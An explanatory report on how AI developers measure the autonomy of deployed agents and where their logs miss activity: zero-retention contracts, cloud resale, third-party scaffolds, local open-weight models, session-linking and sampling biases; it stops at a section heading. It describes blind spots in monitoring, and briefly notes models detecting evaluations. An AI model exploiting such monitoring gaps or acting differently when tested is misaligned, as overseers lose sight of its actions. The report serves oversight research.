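# AI agent use that developers cannot see: zero-retention contracts, cloud resale, third-party scaffolds and local open-weight models

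## What a developer can learn from a request to its model

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, searching the web or sending messages. It consists of a language model, which takes in text and produces text, and ordinary software that carries out the actions. Companies use agents to repair software, answer customers and watch inboxes. Agents differ a good deal in how much they do before a person looks at the work, which matters to employers and regulators because an error can spread further when nobody is watching for it.

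Most public knowledge of how independently agents work comes from the logs of developers, the companies that train the models. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the best-known study of this kind. A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026, but it describes only that product. A developer's logs contain only the data that reaches the developer and is kept, which depends on the route a request takes.

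### The path of a request

Suppose a programmer at an online shop finds that the checkout page adds sales tax twice. She opens a coding agent on her laptop and tells it to fix the bug and deploy the corrected code to the live site.

A programmer's message goes first to the scaffold (also called a harness), the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, defines the scaffold as every part of the agent that is fixed code, as opposed to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the scaffold of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles such a message. The scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission, and finally the programmer's text.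 It then sends the prompt to the model's API, the channel through which other programs use a model.

The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request to use one tool, such as one that opens the file that computes the tax. The model cannot open the file itself, so the scaffold opens it on the laptop, adds its contents to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The loop continues through the edit, the tests and the deploy command until the model returns a final message. Bolin notes that one instruction can set off hundreds of tool calls. A session is the full series of requests for one piece of work.

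| Step in the tax repair | Where it happens | Who can hold a record |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer types her instruction | Her laptop | The shop |
| The scaffold sends the prompt | Between the laptop and the company that runs the model | The shop, and the company that runs the model |
| The model returns a tool call | The computers that run the model | The company that runs the model, and the shop |
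| A person or a setting approves the call | The laptop | The shop |
| The scaffold runs the tool | The laptop or the shop's servers | The shop; the company that runs the model gets only the result |
| The new code goes live | The shop's web host | The shop and its host |

The maker of the scaffold may also receive telemetry, which is usage data that a product sends automatically to the company that makes it. According to Anthropic's *Data usage* page, for example, Claude Code sends data on speed, reliability and usage patterns but no code or file paths, and users can switch this off. The full transcript stays on the user's machine for 30 days by default.

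Anthropic's *How tool use works* lists web search and code execution among the tools that Anthropic can run on its own servers. When it does, it sees the action as well as the request. According to the same page, the vast majority of tool traffic involves tools that the customer's code runs, and for these Anthropic receives a description of the tool and whatever result the customer returns. A tool can also belong to an outside service, which keeps data under its own rules.

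### Why autonomy belongs to a deployment

Autonomy is the degree to which an agent works without human direction and oversight in a given deployment, meaning a particular combination of model, scaffold, settings and users. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) says that an agent gains autonomy only as outside direction or oversight becomes rarer or weaker. With the same model and the same bug, the programmer can have the agent ask before every command, or she can give it more autonomy by letting it run and looking at the live site afterwards.

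*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five versions of an agent with the same model, tools, environment and user request, a question about the economic impact of generative AI. The user operates the least autonomous version and only observes the most autonomous one. These are design sketches and not an experiment, but they show that autonomy can vary while the model stays the same. Anthropic likewise treats autonomy as the combined result of the model's behaviour, the way the user supervises it and the product's design.

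Capability still matters, because nobody can usefully leave an agent alone with a bug it can't find. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) uses two scales, one for what an agent is technically able to do and one for the autonomy its deployer allows. Each capability level has a maximum permissible level of autonomy, and the deployer may choose a lower one. A capability test therefore estimates that maximum. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most existing evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so they too are better evidence of the maximum than of the autonomy agents have in practice.

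Better tests before release would not close that gap. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out that such tests mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot account for real use. The same input can also produce different behaviour on different occasions, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated. Nor can a test before release show how much autonomy the agent will have in the shop, because that depends on whether the programmers read each command before they click "yes". Someone has to observe this once the shop starts using the agent, and observers may still disagree on what to count because, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel remark, the field has no standard measure of autonomy.

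### Four layers of records

An observer of the tax repair might see its metadata, its customer content, the session that links its requests, or its outcome in the world. An observer who can see one of these layers can't necessarily see the others.

A request's metadata records the account, the time, the model and the number of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), but not the request's content. OpenAI classes it as "system data", which also includes account details and billing. Suppose the repair took twelve requests over nine minutes, the first with 10,000 tokens of input and each later one with 2,000 more than the one before. This steady growth strongly suggests an agent, because a scaffold such as Codex resends the entire history each time. The resending also makes token counts a misleading measure of volume. The twelve inputs total 252,000 tokens, although the last,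 which contains all the earlier ones, is only 32,000 tokens long. Total input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a jump in an account's token count could mean longer runs rather than more runs.

Apart from timing, request metadata contain little evidence of how autonomously an agent is working. During a forty-second gap between two requests, a person could be studying a proposed command, or a slow set of tests could just as easily be running.

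A developer can learn far more from customer content, meaning the prompts sent to the model and the outputs it returns. The last request of the repair contains nearly the full record of the work: the instruction, the faulty file, the edit, the test results and the deploy command. With Codex it also includes the rules on when the agent must ask permission. A reader could see that the programmer set a goal and left the method to the agent. Anthropic had a model make this kind of judgment about single tool calls, rating their autonomy from 1 to 10, and a group of calls that deployed bug fixes to live web applications averaged 4.8. The content usually doesn't show how the command was approved, because its output can look the same whether the programmer considered it for a minute or a setting allowed it automatically.

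It is hard for the developer to tell which requests belong to the same session. Forty programmers may share the shop's account, and the twelve requests arrive mixed with everyone else's. In principle the developer could link them by their overlap, since each Codex prompt begins with the whole previous prompt. But when a conversation grows too long, the scaffold replaces the history with a condensed version, and the overlap is lost. Subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts, complicate the task further. Anthropic reports that it has no reliable way to group requests into sessions when they reach its public API from other companies' software.

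A developer that writes the scaffold can avoid the problem. Claude Code stamps every request with a session identifier and marks those that come from subagents. Anthropic's *Claude Code gateway compatibility guide* recommends that companies routing Claude Code's traffic through their own servers use the identifier to group requests without reading their content. An observer can therefore see the session layer with less intrusion on users' privacy. Once the requests are linked, the tax repair appears as one instruction followed by eleven tool calls over nine minutes, without further input from the programmer.

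Claude Code can produce a still more direct record of autonomy. Anthropic's monitoring documentation describes an event for each tool call that records whether the call was accepted or rejected, whether a person or a setting made that decision, and which permission mode was in force. The customer's administrators can export these events to their own monitoring system, with prompt text and tool contents left out by default. The label for automatic approval covers approvals based on company policy, tools that are inherently safe, rules the user saved earlier and, in interactive use, permission the user gave earlier in the session for the rest of it. Counting every such approval as unsupervised would therefore overstate the agent's autonomy.

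The developer also cannot tell from the requests whether the new code went live and stayed live. The deploy command reported success, but it may have put the code on a test copy of the site. The shop's release system may have held the change until a colleague had read it, or someone may have reversed it an hour later. Anthropic acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish a real action from a simulated one, and that an agent that appears autonomous in its requests may have a human reviewer later in the process. Only the shop could find out what happened, by matching its release records to the session.

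### Training on data, storing it and reviewing it

Training on data means using it to improve a model, storing it means keeping it after the request is complete, and reviewing it means having a person or a program examine it. A company can do any of these without the other two, except that a person can hardly review data that nobody has stored. Customers often mistakenly assume that a promise not to train on their data also means that nobody keeps or reads it.

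OpenAI's API terms include most of the combinations. Since March 2023 the company has not trained on API data unless the customer opts in, but by default it keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts and responses. It keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or the prevention of harm requires it. Under Private Retention, OpenAI encrypts the content it stores and bars human review unless the law demands it. Under Safety Retention, staff may read content that automatic classifiers have flagged. Another option allows software to check content for safety while keeping the guarantee against storage.

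Anthropic says it keeps consumer users' data for five years if they allow training on it and for 30 days if they refuse. It keeps business customers' data for 30 days by default and does not train on their prompts or code unless they choose to supply them for training.

The three promises affect the measurement of autonomy to very different degrees. A promise not to train has no effect, because the logs are just as complete. A limit on storage is more serious. If the text expires after 30 days, the developer has to extract its statistics before then, and a researcher who later devises a better measure of autonomy cannot apply it to last year's sessions. A bar on human review still allows the developer to count, but makes the counts harder to check. In its February study, Anthropic relied on its own model to classify tool calls, and its researchers could not inspect the underlying data by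 hand.

### Four blind spots

The tax repair has so far been an easy case, in which the developer could run the model, store the content for a month and supply the scaffold. Much agent activity differs in at least one of these ways.

Zero data retention is a contract term under which customer content passes through the developer's computers but is not stored afterwards, with stated exceptions. In cloud resale, a customer buys access to the model through another company's cloud platform, and that company may run the model and hold the records instead of the developer. With a third-party scaffold, the developer receives the requests, but another firm's software holds the session and the approvals. A local agent runs its model on hardware the user controls, so its requests need not reach the developer.

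Local agents depend on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that a developer cannot recall the weights once it has released them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) puts these models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the ability. Switching to one can take very little effort. Codex sends its requests to a configurable address, and Bolin explains that this can point to any service that accepts the same format. The programmer could change that one line and keep working in the same scaffold, and her requests would no longer appear in OpenAI's logs.

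The blind spots also overlap, since a company can use another firm's scaffold with a model it buys through a cloud. Each observer can measure only a share of all agent activity, called its coverage, and the trend within that share may differ from the overall trend. If the customers who trust agents most moved to local models, a developer could see autonomy fall in its logs while it rose everywhere else. Tracking autonomy across all agent use would require comparable records, at least at the session level, for a known share of the activity on every route. Whether developers could assemble those records, separately or together, depends on how much activity each blind spot hides and who else holds the missing records.

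## Agents built by other companies on a developer's model

Many companies that sell agents write their own scaffold and pay a developer for each request to its model. Anthropic's February 2026 study is the most useful case for judging how much of this use the developer cannot see, because it covers both Claude Code and the agents that thousands of customers have built on Anthropic's public API.

### Whole sessions and single tool calls

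Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn begins when Claude starts work on an instruction and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat. Anthropic suspects this was because newer users brought different work, as the user base doubled between January and mid-February, and because people had gone back from holiday projects to more tightly defined tasks.

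The rise in turn length was smooth across model releases, which suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it, along with better models. Turn length alone can't separate these causes. Faster models and subagents working in parallel also shorten turns without any increase in supervision.

Because Anthropic writes the scaffold, it could also count approvals and interruptions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic infers that experienced users stop checking each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. An observer with only the approval figures would probably have concluded that experienced users supervise less.

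Claude also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. In Claude Code's records, it did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on the most complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period.

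Some of the rise in automatic approval may come from the product's settings. During the study, Claude Code asked users to approve every action unless they changed this setting, and many may have taken a while to change it. Willison (2026), who writes a blog about AI tools, reports that by August 2026 Anthropic had made "auto mode" the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. If Anthropic counted this mode as automatic approval, repeating the measurement would show a jump that had little to do with trust.

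Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API and had Claude judge each one from the standing instructions and the conversation up to that point. About 80% of the calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

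The published figures for Claude Code and for the API use different measures. A share of sessions with automatic approval can't be compared with a share of tool calls with a person involved, and a single tool call doesn't show how long the agent worked alone. The study therefore doesn't establish whether other companies' agents have more or less autonomy than Claude Code.

### Why the requests do not join up into sessions

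Condensed histories and subagents already make it hard to link requests from the same customer, and agents built by other companies make it harder. The maker of a coding product may send all its users' requests through its own account, so thousands of programmers look like one API customer. It may also start every prompt with the same long instructions. Prompts from unrelated users would then overlap heavily, so overlap would be poor evidence that two requests belong together.

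The scaffold may also delete old tool results to save money, or try three solutions in parallel and discard two. The developer can't tell from the requests alone which of these the product does, or when an update changes its behavior.

Any method of guessing at sessions will sometimes split one session and sometimes merge two. Suppose an agent works for 90 minutes and its scaffold condenses the history twice. A developer that matches requests by overlap would find three runs of 30 minutes. If the next version of the product condensed the history five times, the developer would find six runs of 15 minutes and might report that autonomy had fallen by half, although the agent still worked alone for 90 minutes. If two programmers gave the product similar instructions at the same moment, the developer might count their sessions as one longer run.

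The product's maker could prevent this by sending a session identifier with each request, as Claude Code does. The maker has little reason of its own to do so, because the model answers just as well without one. Anthropic calls for industry-wide research on how to link requests while preserving privacy.

### Reviews and tests that the requests do not reveal

Suppose two online shops use a customer-service agent built by another company, and the agent calls a tool named "issue refund". In the first shop, the tool pays the customer immediately. In the second, it queues the refund for a clerk to approve or reject the next morning. Both tools return the message "refund submitted", so the model's developer receives identical requests whether or not a person reviews the refund.

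The developer's ratings can also overstate human involvement. In Anthropic's manual validation, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement in a tool call, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. A prompt may contain a person's words only because the agent is moderating or analysing them. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. This is reasonable for involvement that leaves a trace in the prompt, but the estimates miss a clerk who reviews the refund the next morning. The 73% figure could be too high because Claude misread some prompts or too low because it couldn't see some reviewers, and the API data can't show which error is larger.

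An inspector could look for the clerk's queue in the scaffold's code instead. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon et al.) proposes scoring the code that runs an agent without running the agent. The scores cover the agent's possible impact (its actions and environment) and the oversight built into it, including whether a person takes part and whether anyone can observe what the agent does. The paper demonstrates the method on AutoGen, a framework for building agents. The method could distinguish the two refund tools if the inspector had the tools' code as well, but that code belongs to the agent's maker or the shop. Even with the code, the inspector could tell only that a clerk can review refunds, not whether the clerk reads them before approving.

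Tests cause a different kind of error, because the developer can mistake them for real use. To find out whether an agent would steal passwords, a company builds a fictional office, fills it with fake passwords and gives the agent tools that return made-up results. A good test resembles real work as closely as possible, so the requests the developer receives have the same format as real ones and often equally plausible content.

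Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were evaluations. One group of tool calls, for red-teaming (simulated attacks) with stolen credentials, had an average autonomy score of 8.3 out of 10, higher than the groups for trading cryptocurrency or monitoring email inboxes.

Tests can also generate a lot of traffic. A test with 200 scenarios, each run 25 times with 20 tool calls per run, produces 100,000 tool calls with no real-world effect. If companies test their agents more heavily before a launch, the developer could see an increase in highly autonomous and risky actions even though no customer has used the new agent yet.

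### How sampling by tool call favours long tasks

Anthropic sampled individual tool calls from its API, so any sampled call was a hundred times as likely to come from a given task with a hundred calls as from a given task with one. Anthropic acknowledges that this overrepresents work such as software engineering, which involves repeated file edits. The effect can be large. The following table describes a hypothetical API with 900 short tasks and 100 long ones.

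| | Short tasks | Long tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Tool calls per task | 2 | 72 | 9 on average |
| Total tool calls | 1,800 | 7,200 | 9,000 |
| Tasks with a person involved | 810 (90%) | 40 (40%) | 850 (85%) |
| Tool calls with a person involved | 1,620 | 2,880 | 4,500 (50%) |

A person takes part in 85% of the tasks but only 50% of the tool calls, because the long tasks make up a tenth of the tasks and four-fifths of the calls. The 85% describes how people use agents, and the 50% describes the volume of agent activity.

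Now suppose the long tasks grow from 72 calls to 162 each, and people supervise the same tasks as before. The long tasks then account for 16,200 of 18,000 calls. The share of calls with a person involved falls from 50% to 45%, while the share of tasks with a person involved stays at 85%. A developer that tracked only tool calls would report less supervision, although the agents had only taken more steps.

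The usual correction weights each call by one divided by the number of calls in its session, but the developer doesn't know that number. Each sampled call comes with its history, so a researcher could make a rougher correction by keeping only calls with no earlier tool call, which would count each task about once. But the result would describe only how tasks begin, and a condensed history or a new subagent would look like a new task. Since both are more common in long tasks, some of the original bias would return.

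The developer doesn't have this difficulty with its own chat product, where it knows which messages form a conversation. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) used two methods to sample conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai website. One samples the model's outputs and then removes duplicates from the same conversation, which still favours long conversations. The other samples conversations directly, giving long and short ones equal weight.

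### How Clio groups records and loses rare uses

Anthropic built Clio, now called Anthropic Insights (*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026), to study usage without having people read conversations. This kind of analysis produced the February study's groups of similar tool calls, such as bug fixes for live web applications.

Clio first has a model answer a set of questions about each record, such as what task the user wants done. Tamkin and colleagues call each question a facet, and they tell the model to leave out names and other identifying details. A second program turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers. Clio then groups the answers with a method called k-means, which places a chosen number of centres among the answers, assigns each answer to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position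 of its answers, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

A model names each group by reading 50 summaries from inside it and 50 similar ones from outside, then writing a title and description that distinguish the group. Before analysts see any groups, Clio removes those with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes those whose descriptions still contain private information.

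The method works well for topics. Tamkin and colleagues made up 19,476 conversations with known subjects, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, against 5% for random guessing. But a rating of autonomy is a judgment about behaviour, which is harder to verify than a topic. Anthropic warns outside researchers in its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) against using those accuracy figures to support judgments about a model's behaviour. For the February study, the company checked its ratings separately, against internal data where it could. It recommends using the autonomy scores more to compare actions than to interpret any single score.

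The minimum group sizes protect customers, since a description of three companies' agents could easily expose one of them, but they also hide rare uses. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's summaries, gives a group of fewer than 50 chats as an example of what Clio would remove. With that minimum, the February study would omit an activity that accounts for one tool call in 100,000, because its sample of 998,481 calls would contain only about ten examples.

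Clio also removes activities that too few customers engage in, even if they account for many calls. If one hospital supplier ran an agent that made 5,000 of the sampled calls, or 0.5% of the sample, Clio would still remove it because it belonged to a single customer. This seriously limits Clio's use for tracking autonomy, since a new and unusually independent kind of agent will probably start with one company or a handful. It would appear in Clio's results only after enough other companies had copied it, and a reader could easily mistake that date for the date the practice began.

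Rare uses can still count towards overall totals, because Clio adds up the answers to multiple-choice and numerical questions. Anthropic merges groups that are too small, so some published groups combine different activities and can obscure rare ones. If 30 calls with an autonomy score of 9 were merged with 270 calls with a score of 4, the combined group would have an unremarkable average of 4.5.

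Anthropic's safety staff can see more than its published research shows. Tamkin and colleagues explain that for safety investigations, the company drops the minimum group sizes and can link results to individual accounts, with access limited to a small number of authorised people. Even then, Clio isn't suited to finding a single extreme case, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

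Anthropic's published groups will probably lose more detail. Before releasing data in August 2026, Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify its users. They identified nobody, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the description had kept phrases peculiar to that tool. Anthropic notes that a widely used scaffold could be identified the same way, and it plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially. The scaffold's name would be valuable for a study of autonomy, because the scaffold determines when the agent has to ask permission.

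### Whose agents the usage studies include

The February study's API sample is unusual because it includes other companies' agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the June report on Claude Code sessions, has better measures but a narrower sample. A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took around ten actions per user instruction, sometimes more than a hundred. A model also listed the decisions in each session and attributed them to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do (planning) but only 20% of those on how to do it (execution). Claude took about 16 actions per turn when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made most of the execution decisions.

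Nobody could calculate these shares from isolated tool calls. Anthropic could also check the model's session labels against automatic telemetry, which recorded code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code. A developer has no such telemetry to check against when another company built the agent.

The June study leaves out non-interactive use, in which a script or another program starts Claude Code without a person taking part. Anthropic describes this as a substantial share of activity and a priority for future work. Such use is probably the most autonomous, so a trend from interactive sessions may miss much of the change. The kind of work also changed within interactive sessions. Over seven months, fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of sessions, while operating software, analysing data and writing documents grew. This shift alone could explain a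 change in the average length of a run.

Outside researchers have had access to an even smaller population. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three research groups design their own questions and receive aggregated answers. One was METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Anthropic's appendix, METR's data came from about 250,000 Claude Code conversations by consumers who had let Anthropic train on their data. The pilot included no Team, Enterprise or API customers, so it provided no information about agents that other companies had built on Claude.

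| Study | Sample | Agents built by other companies | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues, main usage results | 1 million Claude.ai conversations, October 2024 | None | Free and Pro users only |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Interactive Claude Code use and 998,481 API tool calls | Included as isolated tool calls | No sessions on the API |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | About 400,000 Claude Code sessions, October 2025 to April 2026 | None | No non-interactive use |
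| METR's part of the 2026 pilot | About 250,000 Claude Code conversations, April and May 2026 | None | Only consumers who allowed training |

A company that sells an agent can study all the sessions in its own product, whoever trained the model. Yang and colleagues (2025), cited by Anthropic, studied usage data from Perplexity, an AI search company, and found that productivity and learning tasks dominated. In Anthropic's API sample, software engineering accounted for nearly half of all tool calls. The two results come from different customers, and Anthropic's sampling method also favours programming, so both could be accurate without either describing agents in general.

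Anthropic does not say in the February post whether the API sample included customers with zero data retention, or requests that reached Claude through another company's cloud. Its earlier practice suggests that zero-retention customers were absent. Tamkin and colleagues excluded them from the published results on consumer use, and excluded at least the trusted organisations with such agreements from the safety investigations. If the February study did the same, its "thousands of customers" left out many with the strictest privacy requirements, who may well supervise their agents differently.

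### One task, three developers

A product's maker can also split one task among models from several developers, perhaps using an expensive model for planning and a cheaper one for routine edits. Suppose the programmer whose checkout page adds sales tax twice asks such a product to fix the bug.

The product first sends her instruction to a model from Developer A, which opens three files and writes a plan in one minute. A model from Developer B receives the plan and spends ten minutes on twelve tool calls, editing the code and running tests. A model from Developer C makes one tool call to open the finished change and approves it after a minute. The product then shows the change to the programmer, who reads it for four minutes and clicks "approve". Ordinary code in the product, not a model, puts the new version on the live site.

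| Observer | Records it holds | How the work would probably look |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | The instruction, three tool calls and the plan | A person asked for help with a plan |
| Developer B | The plan, twelve tool calls and the test results | An agent carried out detailed instructions |
| Developer C | The finished change, one tool call and a verdict | A program requested a code review |
| The product's maker | Everything above, the programmer's approval and the release | An agent worked alone for 12 minutes, and a person checked the result |

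Developer B is the most likely to misjudge the agent's autonomy. The detailed plan in its prompt reads like a set of orders, and an agent that follows explicit human instructions scores low on Anthropic's autonomy scale. But another model wrote the plan. A classifier that mistook it for a person's instructions would find human involvement where there was none, a mistake Claude sometimes made in Anthropic's validation. None of the three developers receives a record of the person who did check the work.

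The developers couldn't correct this by adding their figures together. They would get the right number of tool calls, sixteen, but if each developer counted its own requests as one session, they would report three sessions averaging four minutes, when the product had run one session with twelve minutes of unattended work.

Changes in the product would also look like changes in autonomy, even though the shop's programmers were supervising the agent just as they did before. If the maker had Developer B's model write the plans too, Developer B would see its typical run grow from ten minutes to eleven and from twelve tool calls to fifteen, and Developer A would lose all the product's traffic.

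### Who would receive the traces

Software engineers can already connect scattered records with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what a program does and exporting the records to a monitoring system. A program that follows the standard can give a whole piece of work one trace identifier. Each step, called a span, carries that identifier, its own start and end times, and a reference to the step that caused it. If the coding product recorded the tax repair this way, all sixteen tool calls would appear in the right order under one identifier, regardless of which developer ran which model. The approval and the release could appear there too, if the product's maker chose to record them.

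This would largely solve the session problem for whoever receives the trace. The people who operate the software choose where it is sent, and the standard doesn't specify a recipient. With Claude Code, those people are the customer's administrators.

Such records can end up with companies that analyse software teams' work, such as Jellyfish. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combined OpenTelemetry data from customers' use of Claude Code with their activity on GitHub, where programmers store and review code. The median run lasted one minute and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes, about twice Anthropic's January figure. The comparison is loose because Jellyfish studied its own customers, covered newer models and rounded to whole minutes.

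Jellyfish could connect these runs to results that Anthropic doesn't normally see. The longest 0.1% of turns averaged 0.40 commits (saved changes to a project's code), compared with 0.02 for turns below the 90th percentile. Jellyfish also found that long runs often include a lot of waiting, which can make agents look highly autonomous if they are judged by run length alone. One agent had run for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automatic build and test process to finish, and another performed a check every ten minutes.

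Traces also contain only what the scaffold's maker chose to record. Jellyfish Research could not tell whether a person had interrupted a run or only added information, and its data had no field that directly recorded whether a person or a script had started Claude Code. It reports little human involvement in 83% of the longest turns, but a turn by definition lasts until a person next types something, so a long turn must contain a long period without instructions.

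In the tax repair, how much the developers could reconstruct would depend largely on what the product's maker passed on. If the maker sent only the trace identifier with each request, Developer B could reliably join its own twelve tool calls instead of guessing from overlap. It would still not see the planning, the review or the programmer's approval. To reassemble the whole session, the three developers would have to exchange records, or the maker would have to send the complete trace to one of them.

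Commercial interests make either arrangement difficult. Tamkin and colleagues observe that competition discourages model providers from releasing usage data, even when the public would benefit, because the data could reveal their customers to rivals. A company that builds a coding product on Anthropic's model has a similar worry about Anthropic, which sells its own coding agent to the same programmers. A complete trace would show Anthropic which tasks the product gave to competing models and how its users responded.

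## Zero data retention: what is not stored and what is still seen

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a company can send requests directly to a developer's API and leave almost no record there of what its agents did. ZDR limits what the developer keeps, but the requests still pass through the developer's systems.

### What the contracts promise

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it will not retain their prompts or the model's responses after it has processed a request. Its developer documentation is more exact and separates abuse-monitoring logs from application state. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs to enforce its rules. Application state is content that a feature has to save to work, such as an uploaded file or a conversation the customer wants to continue later.

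Modified Abuse Monitoring, the weaker of OpenAI's two main privacy options, keeps customer content out of the logs but does not change how application state is stored. Zero data retention (ZDR) does the same for the logs, and on the two main channels for model requests it also turns off response storage, even if the customer's code asks for it. Both options require OpenAI's approval, and customers who use them become responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's rules.

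OpenAI can also deny a customer both options for a particular model, after notifying the customer in writing. It then stores content under Private Retention or Safety Retention. It uses Safety Retention only when it reasonably needs the content to investigate or prevent severe risks.

| OpenAI arrangement | Content available for abuse monitoring | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Prompts and responses, normally for up to 30 days | OpenAI |
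| Modified Abuse Monitoring | None after the request, except images flagged as possible child abuse | Nobody, although some features still store content |
| ZDR | None after the request, with the same exception | Nobody, unless the customer keeps its own copy |
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Prompts and responses, for automated analysis | The customer |
| Private Retention | Encrypted content, which may include flagged material and a sample of other requests | OpenAI, whose staff may not read it unless the law requires it |
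| Safety Retention | Content that classifiers flag as a likely violation | OpenAI, whose staff may read it |

Anthropic offers ZDR only on eligible APIs, products that run on a company's commercial API key, and Claude Code for Enterprise plans. Its chat product for enterprises keeps standard retention. If a law firm has a ZDR agreement, Anthropic could therefore discard its programmers' Claude Code sessions but store its lawyers' chats. Some features also override the agreement. For example, Anthropic keeps files uploaded through its Files API until the customer deletes them.

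Both companies let a customer apply ZDR to part of its work. A bank could choose it for the project that handles client accounts and allow ordinary logging for the one that tests its website. The developer would then keep content only from the bank's less sensitive agents, which the bank may well supervise less closely.

OpenAI's rules on where data is stored probably bias its logs further. Customers can have their content stored in a chosen region, but for any region outside the United States they need approval for special retention controls, which in most of those regions means ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring. A Japanese insurer that wants its data stored in Japan is therefore excluded from OpenAI's content logs, even if it has no objection to being logged. Companies outside the United States can still use OpenAI's global service with default logging, so the size of this bias depends on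 how many need regional storage.

### What the developer still sees

Safety classifiers, programs that sort content into harmful and harmless, check ZDR requests as they arrive. According to *Covered Models*, Anthropic's policy page about its strongest models, the company's real-time classifiers and enforcement systems apply to all traffic, whatever the customer's storage terms.

A classifier that checks one request at a time can examine much of an agent's work. In the tax repair, for example, it would briefly have access to nearly the full session through the last request. It can't compare that session with yesterday's, and it misses whatever the scaffold has condensed or handed to a subagent.

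Under zero data retention (ZDR), a developer may still keep a classifier's judgment about a session without keeping the session itself. OpenAI describes its abuse-monitoring logs as containing both customer content and metadata derived from it, such as classifier outputs, and ZDR excludes only the content. OpenAI also says that its existing safety systems give it a signal about the type of activity involved.

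OpenAI also keeps system data, which includes account and billing details, usage statistics, support requests, profiles of people who use the service directly, and structured output schemas. A schema is a template that the model's answer must follow. If a shop's template had fields for "refund amount" and "name of approving clerk", OpenAI could learn something about what the agent does and how it is supervised without storing any prompts.

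Images are the main exception to zero data retention. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it scans images and files when they arrive and keeps any flagged image for manual review, even under ZDR. The scan covers screenshots from agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Hardly any of the images OpenAI keeps this way would help measure autonomy.

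OpenAI also stores some data briefly for technical reasons. Prompt caching saves the model's intermediate calculations so that the model can reuse them when a new prompt begins the same way as an earlier one. OpenAI encrypts these calculations and keeps them for at most 24 hours on the machines that run the model. If a customer asks for a response in the background, OpenAI keeps it on disk for about ten minutes so that the customer can collect it. All of this data expires too soon to support a study of trends.

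### Why it matters who runs the loop

An API consists of endpoints, addresses that each provide one function. OpenAI lists whether ZDR can apply to each endpoint, and the list separates agents by who stores their state.

| OpenAI endpoint | Application state stored by default | Eligible for ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 30 days | Yes, with limits |
| Chat Completions | None, with exceptions | Yes, with limits |
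| Conversations | Until deleted | No |
| Agents | Until deleted | No |
| Assistants | Until deleted | No |

The tax repair can qualify for ZDR if the shop's scaffold runs on the programmer's laptop and sends the full history through the Responses endpoint, but not if OpenAI holds the agent's state through the Agents endpoint. The shop's ZDR agreement would not prevent it from choosing the wrong endpoint, and OpenAI warns that ineligible endpoints may store application state even when a customer has ZDR switched on.

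A change of endpoint could therefore look like a change in agent autonomy. If a company runs 1,000 long agent sessions a month on its own servers under ZDR, then moves 300 of them to agents that OpenAI hosts, OpenAI's stored records of the company's long sessions would rise from none to 300 a month, even though the agents were working as before.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

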